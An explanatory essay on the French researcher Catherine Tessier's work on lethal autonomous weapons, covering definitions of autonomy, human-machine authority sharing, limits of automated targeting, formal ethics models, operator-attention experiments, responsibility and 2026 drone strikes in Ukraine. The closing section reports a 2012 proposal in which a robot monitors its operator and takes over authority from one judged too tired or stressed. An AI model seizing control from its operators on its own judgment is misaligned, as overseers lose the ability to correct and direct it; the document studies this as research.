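# Catherine Tessier on lethal autonomous weapons and human control

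## Who Tessier is and what she means by autonomy in a weapon

Catherine Tessier is a French researcher in robotics and artificial intelligence at ONERA in Toulouse, France's national aerospace laboratory, which also does defence research. Her main subject is authority sharing, or how a machine's programs and a human operator divide decisions. Mercier, Tessier and Dehais (2008), in *Adaptive Autonomy for a Human-Robot Architecture*, treated that division as something that changes during a mission. According to a profile in CNRS News, *Raja Chatila and Catherine Tessier*, she also works on modelling ethical reasoning, which means trying to write moral theories in a form that a program can apply. She is ONERA's research integrity and ethics officer. According to the CCNE, France's national ethics committee, she sat on the expert group that helped prepare UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics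 of AI. Tessier (2026), in a March lecture titled *Éthique et intelligence artificielle*, argued that ethical reflection has to accompany a technology from its origin. Since 2020 she has also belonged to the Comité d'éthique de la défense, the French defence ministry's ethics committee. Its opinions, such as the 2021 *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie des systèmes d'armes létaux*, are collective, so they are not evidence of her own views.

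The weapons she writes about go by the name of lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. In the usual definition, such a weapon selects and engages targets without human intervention, and to engage a target is to open fire on it. States have discussed LAWS in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. They are debating a ban or a moratorium. Any such weapon would also have to respect international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war. Chatila and Tessier, in *A Guide to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a short article of 2018 for general readers, name three of its principles:

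- humanity, which forbids unnecessary suffering;
- discrimination, which requires fighters to tell military objectives from civilians and their property;
- proportionality, which requires the means to fit the effect sought. Lawyers usually put this one more exactly, as a ban on attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive beside the military advantage.

### Her texts, and whose words they are

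Tessier wrote most of her work on weapons with other people. In *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots* (2012), Gros, Tessier and Pichevin reviewed the moral questions that armed robots raise. Florian Gros was her colleague at ONERA, and Thierry Pichevin worked at the Saint-Cyr military academy. Their paper appeared in the *RDA2 2012 Proceedings*, from a workshop that Tessier helped to organise. Tessier and Dehais (2012) described the engineering behind authority sharing in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*. Tessier then wrote alone on robot autonomy, in a chapter for a 2015 French book on drones and killer robots, which she updated in English in 2017. Didier Danet, one of the book's editors, presented the book in Theatrum Belli's *Drones et « killer robots »*, where he called her chapter essential because it proposes a rigorous definition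 of autonomy.

Her most direct statements on weapons come from two 2018 articles. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, criticised the 2015 open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia is a computer scientist at Sorbonne University and Thomas Powers a philosopher at the University of Delaware. The other is the guide she wrote with the roboticist Raja Chatila, published on 4 September 2018 according to CNRS News' *Killer Robot* page.

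Whole passages of these two articles match almost word for word. Both contain the same objections to the vocabulary, the same account of which functions weapons already automate, and the same series of questions about who would specify the algorithms. Tessier is the only person who signed both. The simplest explanation is that she wrote the shared passages, which is a good reason to credit her with them but not proof. Chatila, Ganascia and Tessier had all signed an article on ethics in robotics research the year before, and Ganascia and Tessier were among the main authors on a project report, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2015), *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents*, so she could have reused text that a colleague wrote.

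### What is wrong with the vocabulary

In both 2018 articles, Tessier and her co-authors object to the term "killer robot". It suggests that the machine intends to kill, perhaps even consciously, which makes no sense for a machine, even one built to destroy. Nobody speaks of a "killer missile" when a missile kills someone. Chatila and Tessier call this the rhetoric of pathos and think it prevents ethical discussion, and Ganascia and colleagues even speak of manipulating the general public.

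The linguistic half of the complaint is weaker than it looks, since English speakers talk about killer heatwaves without implying that the weather has a motive. The other half is fair, because an argument starts poorly when the name determines how readers feel about the machine before anyone has described it. Danet, too, remarks that opponents of these weapons prefer the catchier name.

Her complaint about "autonomous weapon" matters more, because diplomats and engineers use that term as well as campaigners. Different people, scientists included, mean different things by it. The two articles describe three machines that all answer to the name:

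- A machine that reacts automatically to certain predefined signals. A landmine would fit, and so would a sentry gun that fires when it detects movement.
- A machine that automatically recognises a target's signature (a stored model of how the target appears to a sensor) and then works out the best path to reach it. Many homing missiles would fit.
- A machine that searches a given area for a predefined target. This is roughly a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles until it finds something to dive on.

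A treaty against "autonomous weapons" might cover all of these or only the last, and states would argue about it for years.

The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from a 2012 directive of the US Department of Defense. Ganascia and colleagues complain that the open letter truncated it. In the full version, the weapon selects and engages targets without "further" intervention once someone has activated it, and the definition expressly includes weapons that a supervising operator can override. This class is much wider than the one most readers picture when they read "without human intervention", which suggests that nobody is involved at all.

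The word's meaning also varies across Tessier's own publications. In 2012 Tessier and Dehais gave the cruise missile as an example of a machine that is automatic but not autonomous, since people make all the choices before launch. In 2018 Ganascia and colleagues defined autonomy as the capability to function independently of another agent, with non-trivial behaviour in complex and unpredictable environments. They wrote that autonomous weapons have existed for some time by that definition, and their example was a laser-guided missile. But a laser-guided missile homes in on a spot of light that someone shines on the target, so it is hard to see why it should count as autonomous if a cruise missile does not.

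### Autonomy as a relation

Tessier's more careful account treats autonomy as a relation between agents. She and Dehais, drawing on earlier work about software agents, write that an agent X is autonomous with respect to an agent Y about a goal G. Calling a drone autonomous is therefore incomplete without saying from whom and about what. The drone may be autonomous from its pilot in holding its altitude but have no autonomy over where it goes.

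A robot's goals come from people. Gros and two colleagues make this point by comparing robots with Kant's autonomous will, which gives itself laws. Robots have only an autonomy of means, which lets them choose how to reach a goal that an operator has set. Gros and colleagues doubt that anyone should want more than this on a battlefield, since control over robots and their goals is one of the main reasons for using them.

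Tessier also does not think that engineers can leave the operator out in practice. She and Dehais give three reasons: algorithms do only what people designed them to do and cannot cope with unknown situations; humans must make some decisions, such as military ones; and the operator must be able to take over. Some autonomy is still necessary because links fail and operators get busy.

For these reasons both 2012 papers propose to study authority, which describes the machine and the operator together, instead of autonomy. Engineers usually treat autonomy as a property of the machine alone, and designers then forget that the operator can fail too. Tessier and Dehais define agent X as having authority over a resource, such as the steering or the trigger, with respect to agent Y if X can control the resource to Y's detriment. Y loses whatever authority X gains, and vice versa. Authority comes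 in three strengths. Access lets X use the resource, pre-emptability lets X take it from Y whenever X needs it, and a control guarantee prevents Y from taking it back.

Tessier and Dehais also criticize the scales engineers use to rate a machine's autonomy, such as the ten levels Thomas Sheridan published in 1978. They argue that the roles cannot change within a given level, that a handful of levels cannot cover everything that happens on a mission, and that there is no rule for when to move from one level to another. They find it more useful to look at single tasks and ask which agent has been given each, though they admit that finding the best agent for a task is itself a problem.

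The 2018 articles apply this to weapons. Tessier and her co-authors would ask which of a weapon's functions people delegate, or could delegate, to computer programs, within what limits, and how those programs share authority with an operator. These questions would replace the question of whether the weapon is autonomous.

The sensitive functions are identification, which means deciding from sensor data what an object or person is, and engagement. Both articles set navigation aside as non-critical, and programs have long guided and navigated aircraft without causing much concern. Existing weapons can match sensor signals to the signatures of large objects such as tanks, but their software cannot assess what surrounds the tank, including any civilians.

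### The aimed target and the rule

Ganascia and colleagues also try to identify what would be new about an autonomous weapon. For centuries a soldier has aimed at a target and then fired. With an autonomous weapon, a person would specify the target abstractly and in advance, and the machine would fire on whatever met the specification. In their terms, the target has been an "index", something a human points at, and would become a "symbol" that a predefined rule designates. They distinguish this change from an increase in distance, and place the bow, the musket, the bomber and the remotely piloted drone in one series, in which the shooter is progressively farther from the target but still aims.

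The distinction is useful because it shows whom the human is deciding about. A sniper decides about one particular man, while someone who writes a rule decides about anyone who later fits it, including people who were nowhere near the place when the rule was written.

But it is not as new as the three authors suggest. A landmine already follows a rule when it explodes under anything that presses hard enough. Ganascia (2018) makes this point in *La révolution de l'Intelligence artificielle (IA) en autonomie*, an article he wrote alone. He argues that the usual definition is ambiguous only because of the verb "select". Either the weapon sorts what it senses by a criterion that people gave it, as a mine does, and nothing has changed in principle, or it sets its own goals, in which case nobody can explain how to build it and no responsible soldier would want to use it. The signature-matching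 weapons that Tessier and her co-authors describe as already in service also follow rules. Weapons differ in how general the rule is and how long it stays in force.

The contrast between aiming and rule-writing appears only in Tessier's article with Ganascia and Powers. It closely resembles what Ganascia was publishing alone that year, so it may owe more to him than to her. But in 2012 she had already put her name to the underlying idea, that the machine chooses means and people choose ends.

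### Trying the approach on three machines

The crew of an aircraft delegate the holding of course and altitude to the autopilot, within the limits of what the aircraft can safely do, and they can take the controls back. As Ganascia and colleagues note, an autopilot may involve no AI at all. It doesn't identify or engage targets, so even on a bomber it raises no question about LAWS. Even with such a harmless function, though, the sharing of authority can go wrong. Tessier and Dehais describe how an accident can follow when the autopilot has disconnected and the crew do not know it.

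A homing missile is a harder case, because the name covers weapons that delegate different functions to the program. If the missile follows a laser spot, a person has picked out the target and the program only steers. If the missile searches for an object that matches a stored signature, the program also identifies the target, though perhaps only for a few seconds and over a small area. The function-by-function approach distinguishes these two missiles, unlike the word "autonomous". If nobody can redirect the missile after launch, the program also has what Tessier and Dehais call a control guarantee. People mostly tolerate this, presumably because the flight is short and whoever fired had a fair idea of what was there.

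That excuse no longer holds if the flight lasts several hours. A loitering munition may recognise the same tank with the same software, but the person who launched it cannot know who will be standing beside the tank when the munition dives. The important question is then whether an operator looks at the target and approves the strike, or only approved the rule before take-off. The two 2018 articles differ slightly on this point. Chatila and Tessier write that humans supervise the engagement of targets by existing weapons. Ganascia and colleagues write that targeting takes place under human supervision "before and/or during the course of the mission". The "and/or" allows for supervision only before the mission. That is the same as the rule-specified target, which Ganascia and colleagues had conceded a few paragraphs earlier seems terrifying.

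The loitering munition also illustrates an objection to analysing a weapon's functions separately. It is acceptable for a machine to fly over a given area, to recognise tanks if a person checks its answer, and to detonate a warhead when ordered to. An official could approve each of these functions in turn and end up with a machine that flies out, finds a tank and destroys it with nobody watching. People object to the combination, which a list of separate functions may leave out. The usual definition of LAWS is vague, but it does at least include a combination, since the weapon must both select *and* engage targets.

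Tessier's texts offer material for a reply. Gros and colleagues turned to authority to consider the human-machine system as a whole, and asking who holds authority at each moment includes asking who holds it as one function gives way to the next. Both 2018 articles ask whether it is ethically acceptable to leave the decision to kill a human being to the same machine that identified that person as a target, a question about two functions together. Chatila and Tessier also accept that systems with predictable behaviour could become unpredictable in a swarm, and would ban that use, so she plainly does not believe that a weapon is always acceptable when each of its parts is.

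Her texts lack a test for the combinations short of a swarm. An inspector of the loitering munition could use her questions to find the right step to examine, the one from identification to engagement, but not to decide how much checking by an operator is enough. That depends in part on how far anyone can trust the software's identification.

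## What automated targeting can and cannot do

Existing weapons recognise targets using software that compares the signal from a sensor, such as a radar or camera, with a database of signatures. The software reports a match if one of the signatures fits closely enough.

Ganascia and colleagues, as well as Chatila and Tessier, write that automated target recognition generally works on large objects that are "easy" to recognise, such as radars, air bases, tanks and missile batteries. A tank looks like other tanks of its type and like little else, and it is a military object whoever is driving it. Identifying the object therefore largely settles whether one may attack it.

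Automated targeting is limited because the software ignores a target's surroundings. A tank in an empty field and the same tank outside a school produce the same match, so someone else has to notice the school. This limit has eased slightly since 2018, as commercial vision software now routinely finds people in images, and a weapon could in principle count the people near a tank. It still could not identify them or judge how much harm to them the law would allow in order to destroy the tank.

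### What harder targets would require

The controversy is about targets that have no fixed appearance. Chatila and Tessier's example is telling combatants from the wounded who are out of action, in surroundings that keep changing. According to both articles, a weapon that could do this lawfully would need:

- a formal (mathematical) description of the situations it might meet, the things in them that matter and the actions open to it;
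- the ability to recognise from sensor data which situation or thing it is facing;
- a way to test each action against the principles of IHL.

The description is hard to write because, according to both articles, there is no standard situation. Someone must decide in advance which features of a street matter, and the program cannot consider anything they leave out. If it has categories for armed and unarmed people but none for an armed man who is surrendering, it will put him in one of the categories it has. Machine learning has eased this difficulty, since a program can now learn its categories from examples without anyone writing out every situation. But people still choose and label the examples, and they can also fail to include people who are surrendering.

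Targets are harder to recognize automatically when the criterion requires interpreting human behavior. Ganascia and colleagues contrast "target is moving", which a program can check without any AI, with a target that resembles a sketch and is trying to hide. Trying to hide is an intention, which no sensor can measure directly. They also ask how a machine would tell friend from enemy in wars where the fighters wear no uniform.

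In their best example, the three authors argue that if people cannot tell from photographs which children are soldiers and which are playing at war, it is illusory to hope that a machine will learn to do so from the same photographs. As a general principle this is too strong. Software trained on photographs of the retina can tell men's eyes from women's, which eye doctors cannot do by looking, but it could learn this only because medical records gave the patient's sex for every photograph. The example of the children still holds up, mainly because reliable labels are missing. Somebody would have to find out, child by child and in the middle of a war, who really was a soldier, and the answers might not carry over to the next war.

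Engineers have large collections of labelled pictures of particular people's faces and of people carrying guns, so Ganascia and colleagues go too far when they declare it impossible to build a training set for either. The claim is far more plausible for another criterion on their list, membership of a particular group.

Even a very good recogniser can be wrong in many of its alerts if few of the people in an area are combatants. Suppose, using illustrative figures that do not come from Tessier, that 10 of the 1,000 people in a town are combatants, and that the recogniser is right 99% of the time about combatants and civilians alike. It will flag about 10 combatants and about 10 of the 990 civilians, so half of its alerts will be wrong. If the town held a single combatant, the same software would be wrong in about ten alerts out of eleven. For only one alert in twenty to be wrong in the original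 town, the recogniser could mistake only about one civilian in 1,900 for a combatant. Estimating how many of the people a weapon attacks would be civilians therefore requires knowing who is in the area as well as how accurate the recogniser is.

Even a system with perfect recognition would still have to test an attack against IHL. Ganascia and colleagues write that neither discrimination nor proportionality is easy to formalise, because there is no obvious way to derive concrete, objective criteria from such abstract concepts. Discrimination depends partly on conduct, because a civilian who takes up arms loses protection while fighting and regains it afterwards. Proportionality is harder still to formalise, since harm to civilians and military advantage have no common unit. The advantage also depends on the commander's plans. A bridge may have great military value if the enemy is about to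 retreat across it and almost none otherwise, and a drone's camera cannot show which is the case.

### Turning moral theories into rules

With her ONERA colleagues Vincent Bonnemains and Claire Saurel, Tessier built a model that represents a situation as a list of facts, such as whether certain people are alive. Each possible decision leads to an event that changes some of the facts. The model applies several moral theories to each decision and returns "acceptable", "unacceptable" or "undetermined".

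Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, tried the model on a dilemma they devised. A drone has orders to destroy an automated missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before the drone can do so, the launcher fires a missile at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. It can instead destroy the launcher, which saves the factory but lets the missile harm the civilians.

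The model applied three theories. Utilitarian ethics compares the consequences of the two decisions. Deontological ethics considers only whether a decision is good, neutral or bad in itself. The doctrine of double effect, which the three authors say the laws of war draw on, permits a decision with bad effects if the decision is not itself bad, the bad effects are not the means to the good ones, and the bad effects are proportional to the good ones.

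| Theory | Shield the civilians | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, without ranking lives against goods | undetermined | undetermined |
| Utilitarian, with lives ranked above goods | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Deontological | acceptable | acceptable |
| Double effect | unacceptable | depends on how the model combines the facts |

The theories disagree about the dilemma. Surprisingly, double effect forbids the drone to shield the civilians, because the drone's destruction counts as a bad effect and is the means by which they survive. Bonnemains and colleagues are uneasy about this, and ask whether we shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is in danger.

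The bottom right-hand entry in the table matters most for weapons. The designers first had to say which single harms are proportional to which single benefits. They assumed that harm to the civilians is proportional to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. Then they needed a rule for comparing whole sets of harms and benefits, and they tried two:

- Each harm must be proportional to at least one benefit. The harm to the civilians is proportional to saving the factory, so destroying the launcher passes.
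- Each benefit must have at least one harm that is proportional to it. The drone's survival is also a benefit, and the harm to the civilians is not proportional to it, so destroying the launcher fails.

A technical choice about how to combine lists reverses the verdict, even though the facts, the values and the moral doctrine are the same in both cases. Oddly, the decision fails under the second rule because it does some additional good. It would pass if saving the factory were the only benefit on the list.

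Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that nobody can define proportionality once and for all, since it depends mainly on an assessment of the situation. The first version of their model, which Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier published in 2016 in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, treated proportionality as more personal. In that version, the importance of a fact, and so what is proportional to it, depends on the context and on the agent who is judging. Everyone agrees that one should not drop an atomic bomb on a house to get rid of cockroaches, but people disagree about whether a price is too high.

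The 2018 model is also much simpler than a battlefield. It assumes that the facts are certain and that the machine has a complete list of possible decisions and their effects. When it ranks lives above goods, it does so regardless of quantity, so harm to one person would outweigh the loss of any number of factories. A better model could fix some of these problems, and one thought experiment does not prove that no program could judge proportionality well. It does show that the program's designers still make much of the judgement in advance, when they choose the sensors, the facts that count and the rule for combining them. Tessier and her colleagues see a benefit in a formal model because it makes it easier to find exactly where the subjective choices are.

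### The reply to Arkin

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin is much more hopeful. According to Ganascia and colleagues, he argues that robot soldiers would be more ethical than human ones because they would stay cold-blooded in any circumstances and obey the laws of war. The three authors call this argument suspect. A robot can follow the principles of discrimination and proportionality only if someone can express them in a form it can compute, and nobody has shown how to do that.

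Bonnemains and colleagues object to the phrase "more ethical" itself, which other writers on military robots have used too. It suggests that all ethical considerations can be compared on a single scale, which is hardly ever possible in real situations. Their drone has no such scale, and the ethical theories disagree about which of its two choices is better.

This is a good reply to the claim that robots would obey the law, but it is weaker against a more modest version of Arkin's claim. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear or revenge, and a robot would not, even if it judged proportionality no better than they do. It could also wait longer before firing, since it has no life to lose. Arkin's design, as Bonnemains and colleagues describe it, treats the rules of war as constraints on the robot, and a module that learns from results can only make those constraints stricter.

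But a constraint works only if the robot can detect when it applies. An order never to fire on the wounded does not help if the robot cannot recognise a wounded person, and its lack of emotion will not help it do so. The disagreement has continued since the 2018 articles. According to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), the Red Cross vehemently opposes AI weapons without human involvement, while some experts argue that they are safer. Settling the disagreement would require error rates for soldiers and machines in the same situations.

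### The forecast and what has happened since

Ganascia and colleagues argue that machines cannot make these judgements lawfully, although they put it more mildly, saying it is "unclear" how robot soldiers could obey the laws of war. They therefore predict that the formal difficulties "will delay (perhaps indefinitely)" the weapons that the 2015 open letter warned about. The letter had called such weapons feasible within years. They answered that this was certainly wrong, and that the letter's example of armed quadcopters hunting people who meet set criteria belonged in the tabloid press. Chatila and Tessier do not predict any such delay.

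According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, armies in the war in Ukraine had until recently used machine vision at scale only for the end of an attack. A human operator chose the target, then the software locked on to it and the drone completed the attack by itself.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed a student and two men at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian investigators believe that nobody was controlling it. The Russian drones they examined had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The investigators think an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place like a petrol station, where it picks a final target it has learned to recognise, such as a propane tank. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, writes that experts believe these are the first people Russia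 has killed without a human in the loop.

The evidence is fairly good but comes largely from one side of the war. Meduza notes that reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but that the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. In Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the Nvidia chips the best proof that Russia is experimenting with AI, though Nvidia responds that the chips have many uses. Tu.no also reports that the drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station and that its debris killed the three civilians. The attack is therefore evidence that someone launched such a weapon, but not that its target recognition worked.

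Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza reports that no deaths from such attacks there have come to light. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that have autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Tessier regards navigation as non-critical, so guidance alone would matter little here. Beyond Ukraine, Numerama's *Robots tueurs autonomes* (2026) describes autonomy as already present at every stage of military engagement, from observation to the strike.

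"Perhaps indefinitely" was a bad forecast because it assumed that armies would wait until the formal problems were solved, and an army can launch the weapon without solving them. Ganascia and colleagues could have seen this, since elsewhere in the same article they doubt that people who wage dirty wars care much about precision. One could still defend the prediction by reading it narrowly. A propane tank is a large object with a fairly constant appearance, so a drone that finds one is doing what the 2018 articles said weapons could already do. None of these reports describes a drone that can tell a combatant from a civilian.

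The argument about lawful judgement is much stronger. An army's use of a weapon does not show that the weapon can comply with the law, and a program that detects propane tanks does not assess whether the people beside them are civilians. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia do not prove the argument right either, since a person apparently chose to attack a petrol station, and a human pilot might have killed the same three people. The argument would be weaker if a trial showed that a machine could tell fighters from civilians at least as well as trained soldiers, in surroundings new to the machine. A similar trial for proportionality would be hard even to design, because someone would have to supply the correct answers, and Tessier's own model gave two different answers.

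## What human control requires and who is responsible

If software cannot judge reliably whether an attack is lawful, the obvious remedy is to have a person decide. Many states and organisations ask for this under the name of meaningful human control. Chatila and Tessier explain it as the demand that a human being always makes the decision to engage a target, and they attach two conditions that make it harder to meet than it sounds:

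- The human must, in all circumstances, have sufficient and up-to-date information to make the decision.
- Someone must establish how the information that the machine selects and passes on influences the human's understanding and decision.

A person who merely approves strikes may fail both. Suppose an operator receives a picture of a lorry that is 90 seconds old. At 40 km/h, the lorry could now be a kilometre away, so she may be approving a strike on a place it has left. Now suppose the picture is live, but the software has cropped it around the vehicle and labelled it "missile launcher". She might have recognised the vehicle as a lorry without the label and noticed the houses beside it without the cropping. She formally made the decision, but the software selected nearly all the information she based it on.

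Engineers can write the first condition into a specification, for example as a maximum delay. The second is a psychological question that requires experiments on people. Tessier had been involved in related experiments for years when she signed the article.

### What operators miss

Authority sharing should let the machine and the operator make up for each other's weaknesses. But Mercier and colleagues complained in 2008 that most studies have the machine accept the operator's commands without evaluating them. They added that having an operator in the loop does not always ensure the best performance or safety, because people make mistakes.

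Who may start a handover also matters. Tessier and Dehais write that if only the machine can, it may react quickly, but the operator cannot step in when it misbehaves. If only the operator can, a slow or mistaken operator makes things worse. Letting both do it seems best to them if the arrangement is tuned properly, but the designers must then decide who prevails when the two disagree.

*Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) describes an experiment in which fourteen people each steered a ground robot from a distance to identify targets. While the participants had manual control, the experimenters faked a battery failure and the robot began to return to base. The screen showed this in three places: the battery icon turned orange, the mode indicator changed from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Return to base" appeared. Ten participants did not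 understand what was happening and kept trying to identify the target, nine of them for 50 seconds. Yet an eye tracker showed that seven of the ten had looked at at least one of the warnings.

These operators had up-to-date information available, and arguably enough of it. A weapon could therefore formally meet the first condition even if its operator did not know what the weapon was doing. The condition helps only if "having" information means having taken it in.

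In a second experiment, with twelve people, the software replaced the camera picture for four seconds with a message about the battery failure. Ten people handed control back at once. The other two also understood the message, but thought the battery would last and wanted to stay near the targets. This is a good result for a search robot, but on a weapon the same method would hide the picture of the target just when the operator was trying to work out who was there.

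In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) tried to predict confusion about an autopilot's mode. A Petri net is a mathematical model in which tokens move from place to place as the state of a system changes. In this case, one token represents the autopilot's actual mode and another represents the mode the pilot has reason to believe it is in. When the pilot changes the mode, both tokens move. When the autopilot changes mode without the pilot noticing, only the autopilot's token moves, and a later step that needs both tokens can no longer occur. An analyst can look for these blocked steps in the model before a flight.

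The analysis found three conflicts, and the researchers had ten light-aircraft pilots fly a simulated flight that included all of them. Some pilots did not encounter all three because they flew at speeds that did not trigger every conflict.

| What the autopilot did | Pilots who met the conflict | Pilots who solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Climbed to avoid excess speed, when the pilot had to level off below another aircraft | 9 | 1 |
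| Disconnected itself after a brief excess of speed | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off in the middle of a descent | 9 | 1 |

In the first conflict, eight pilots climbed towards the other aircraft and said afterwards that they had not noticed the mode change or the excess height. In the second, the pilots could fix the problem by pressing one button, but half of them took 18 seconds or more to take their first useful action. In the third, nearly all the pilots saw that something was wrong, but only one said he understood it. The others thought the autopilot had failed.

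The pilots knew the purpose of the experiment. Before the test, they had sat through a tutorial on these three behaviours, practised recovering from each, and repeated the autopilot's logic back to the researchers. More training alone is therefore unlikely to be enough for someone supervising a targeting system. Pizziol and colleagues recommend recurrent training, but they also recommend redesigning the automation and having it display the reason for what it does.

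Tessier and Dehais had linked conflicts like these to attentional tunnelling, in which someone concentrates so hard on one problem that they miss alarms. They cite a report by France's air accident investigators that attributed more than 40% of the casualties in light-aircraft crashes to tunnelling. They propose that the machine monitor the operator as well as itself. It would infer tunnelling from physiological and behavioural measurements, then send a warning or change how it and the operator share authority. In 2014 Tessier and several colleagues published a formal method for detecting tunnelling.

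None of this tests the second condition, the influence of what the machine selects. *Human-Robot Systems Facing Ethical Conflicts* (Collart, Gateau and colleagues, 2015), which Tessier co-authored, came closest. Its 22 participants supervised ten drones over a city while two other tasks kept them busy. Then a damaged drone had to crash, and the participant could choose where. In one version of the task, the choice had a moral side, and the drone had a default choice made to look like a moral decision. The researchers expected people to distrust this default but could not test this because 19 of the 22 participants never saw it.

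Only one participant let the drone decide. Choices with a moral side took 14.1 seconds on average and the others 11.9 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant. Collart and colleagues list the poorly designed decision window among the study's limits. The experiment still suggests that a busy person can overlook a default that goes ahead unless someone objects. Human control of a weapon that fires unless its operator vetoes the shot would depend on the operator noticing in time.

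### From the simulator to combat

Nobody in these studies was deciding whether to kill a real person, and no enemy was jamming the link or disguising the target. The groups were small. Pizziol and colleagues also presented their three conflicts in a fixed order, so they cannot fully separate the difficulty of each conflict from the pilots' workload at that point in the flight. We cannot infer from such numbers how often a drone crew would miss a civilian. Real crews may also have several people watching the same target for hours. The kind of mission may affect people's choices too, and Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021) varied it by giving cadets and civilian students similar drone dilemmas in firefighting, military and surveillance settings.

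People would probably overlook warnings in combat too. Trained people missed plain warnings in a quiet laboratory, and fear and fatigue seem unlikely to make them more attentive. The Toulouse studies mostly observed people in conflict with the machine, but someone who approves strikes all day may also agree with it too readily. In a project description, *CE10*, the French research agency ANR lists excessive trust among the effects of supervising automation.

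Some military writers see human slowness as a reason to delegate more. *Armes autonomes et combats à haute intensité* (2022), from CREC, the research centre at the Saint-Cyr military academy, argues that the speed of missiles and aircraft has gradually forced armies to hand decisions to machines, and that countering some attacks is far beyond human perception and thought. Pizziol's findings give this some support, since half of the pilots needed 18 seconds, in which time a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers more than five kilometres.

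The argument is persuasive for a ship under missile attack, where the only decision left to a person may be whether to switch the defences on. Chatila and Tessier do not settle whether that would count as deciding to engage a target. The argument is much weaker for a strike on a parked vehicle, where another 18 seconds of looking usually does little harm.

### Predictability, explanation and swarms

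Even an attentive operator needs a machine whose behaviour she can anticipate. Chatila and Tessier cite principles from an ethics initiative of the IEEE, an international association of engineers. Under these principles, people should be able to predict a weapon's behaviour and trace it afterwards, and the humans responsible should be clearly identified. Chatila and Tessier conclude that systems that can learn should be able to explain their reasoning and decisions clearly to operators.

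Learning can undermine both foresight and tracing. In 2012, Gros and colleagues wrote that when robots learn ethical behaviour from experience, learning never completely removes the risk of unwanted behaviour, and nobody can trace the reasoning behind a given action, so engineers can barely correct it. Gros and colleagues still wanted some learning combined with fixed rules, because fixed rules cannot cover every situation.

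An explanation would have helped the pilots whose aircraft levelled off in mid-descent, and Pizziol and colleagues suggest a wording for it. But the autopilot follows a few written rules, so it can display the one that applied. A neural network that labels a vehicle has no such rule to display, and a program that generates a written explanation may produce one that is plausible but wrong. Tessier similarly warned in her 2026 lecture that chatbots' well-written answers can give people, especially non-experts, an illusion of understanding. An operator who has ten seconds might check less carefully with a fluent explanation than with none.

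Chatila and Tessier also base their proposed ban on swarms on predictability, and a simple hypothetical case supports them. Suppose each drone in a group becomes more likely to report a target when a neighbour has reported one, because two sightings are usually better evidence than one. If one drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, its neighbours become more likely to make the same mistake, and their reports then seem to confirm the first. The group may attack a bus that most of the drones would have ignored on their own. Engineers would not find this problem by testing each drone alone, and they could hardly test every combination, since fifty drones form 1,225 pairs, not counting larger groups.

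La Grande Conversation's *Tuer sans décider* (2026) points out that when a swarm makes lethal decisions in milliseconds, an operator has no time to correct them after launch.

Still, the proposed ban on swarms is broader than the argument for it. The possibility that swarms may behave unforeseeably is a reason to forbid those whose behaviour nobody can keep within known limits. Ten drones that fly in formation to ten targets chosen by a person might stay within such limits, and the article does not define a swarm. The ban is also too narrow in one respect, because two single weapons from opposing armies could react to each other in ways that neither army had tested.

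### Who answers for an armed robot

The 2012 paper by Gros and colleagues distinguishes causal from moral responsibility. A faulty toaster that starts a fire is causally responsible for it, but a soldier who deliberately shoots an innocent person is also morally responsible, because he is conscious, sets his own purposes and can be judged by them. Robots do not set their own purposes and so far have only causal responsibility. To be morally responsible, they would need moral status, which philosophers commonly tie to subjective experience and higher intelligence. Nobody had built a robot with either at the time, though the paper leaves open that someone might. It mentions a test proposed by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, under which a robot has a human's moral status once destroying it is at least as wrong as killing a person.

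Meanwhile, someone else has to be held responsible. Gros and colleagues discuss the option of suing the manufacturer for negligence, but this can require a difficult search through the chain of causes, and even a careful design leaves some margin of error. They prefer vicarious liability, under which a master is responsible for a servant's actions. Responsibility would fall on the closest person in the chain of command who decided on and authorised the robot's deployment, so investigators would not have to trace the causes.

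This rule suits civil liability better than criminal liability. Civil law often makes employers pay for harm that was not their fault. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a court could not properly jail an officer merely for being the closest.

Gros and colleagues apply vicarious liability to the periods when the operator has authority over the robot. For the periods when the robot has authority, they tentatively propose a contract between operator and robot, based on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Whichever breaks it loses authority and is morally responsible for any resulting accident. Each monitors the other, and if one detects the other aiming at a civilian and does nothing, both are equally responsible. The robot could also take over from an operator who was too tired or stressed to carry out the mission. The researchers planned to test the idea in simulated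 battles by leading the operator towards immoral behaviour that the robot was supposed to detect and stop.

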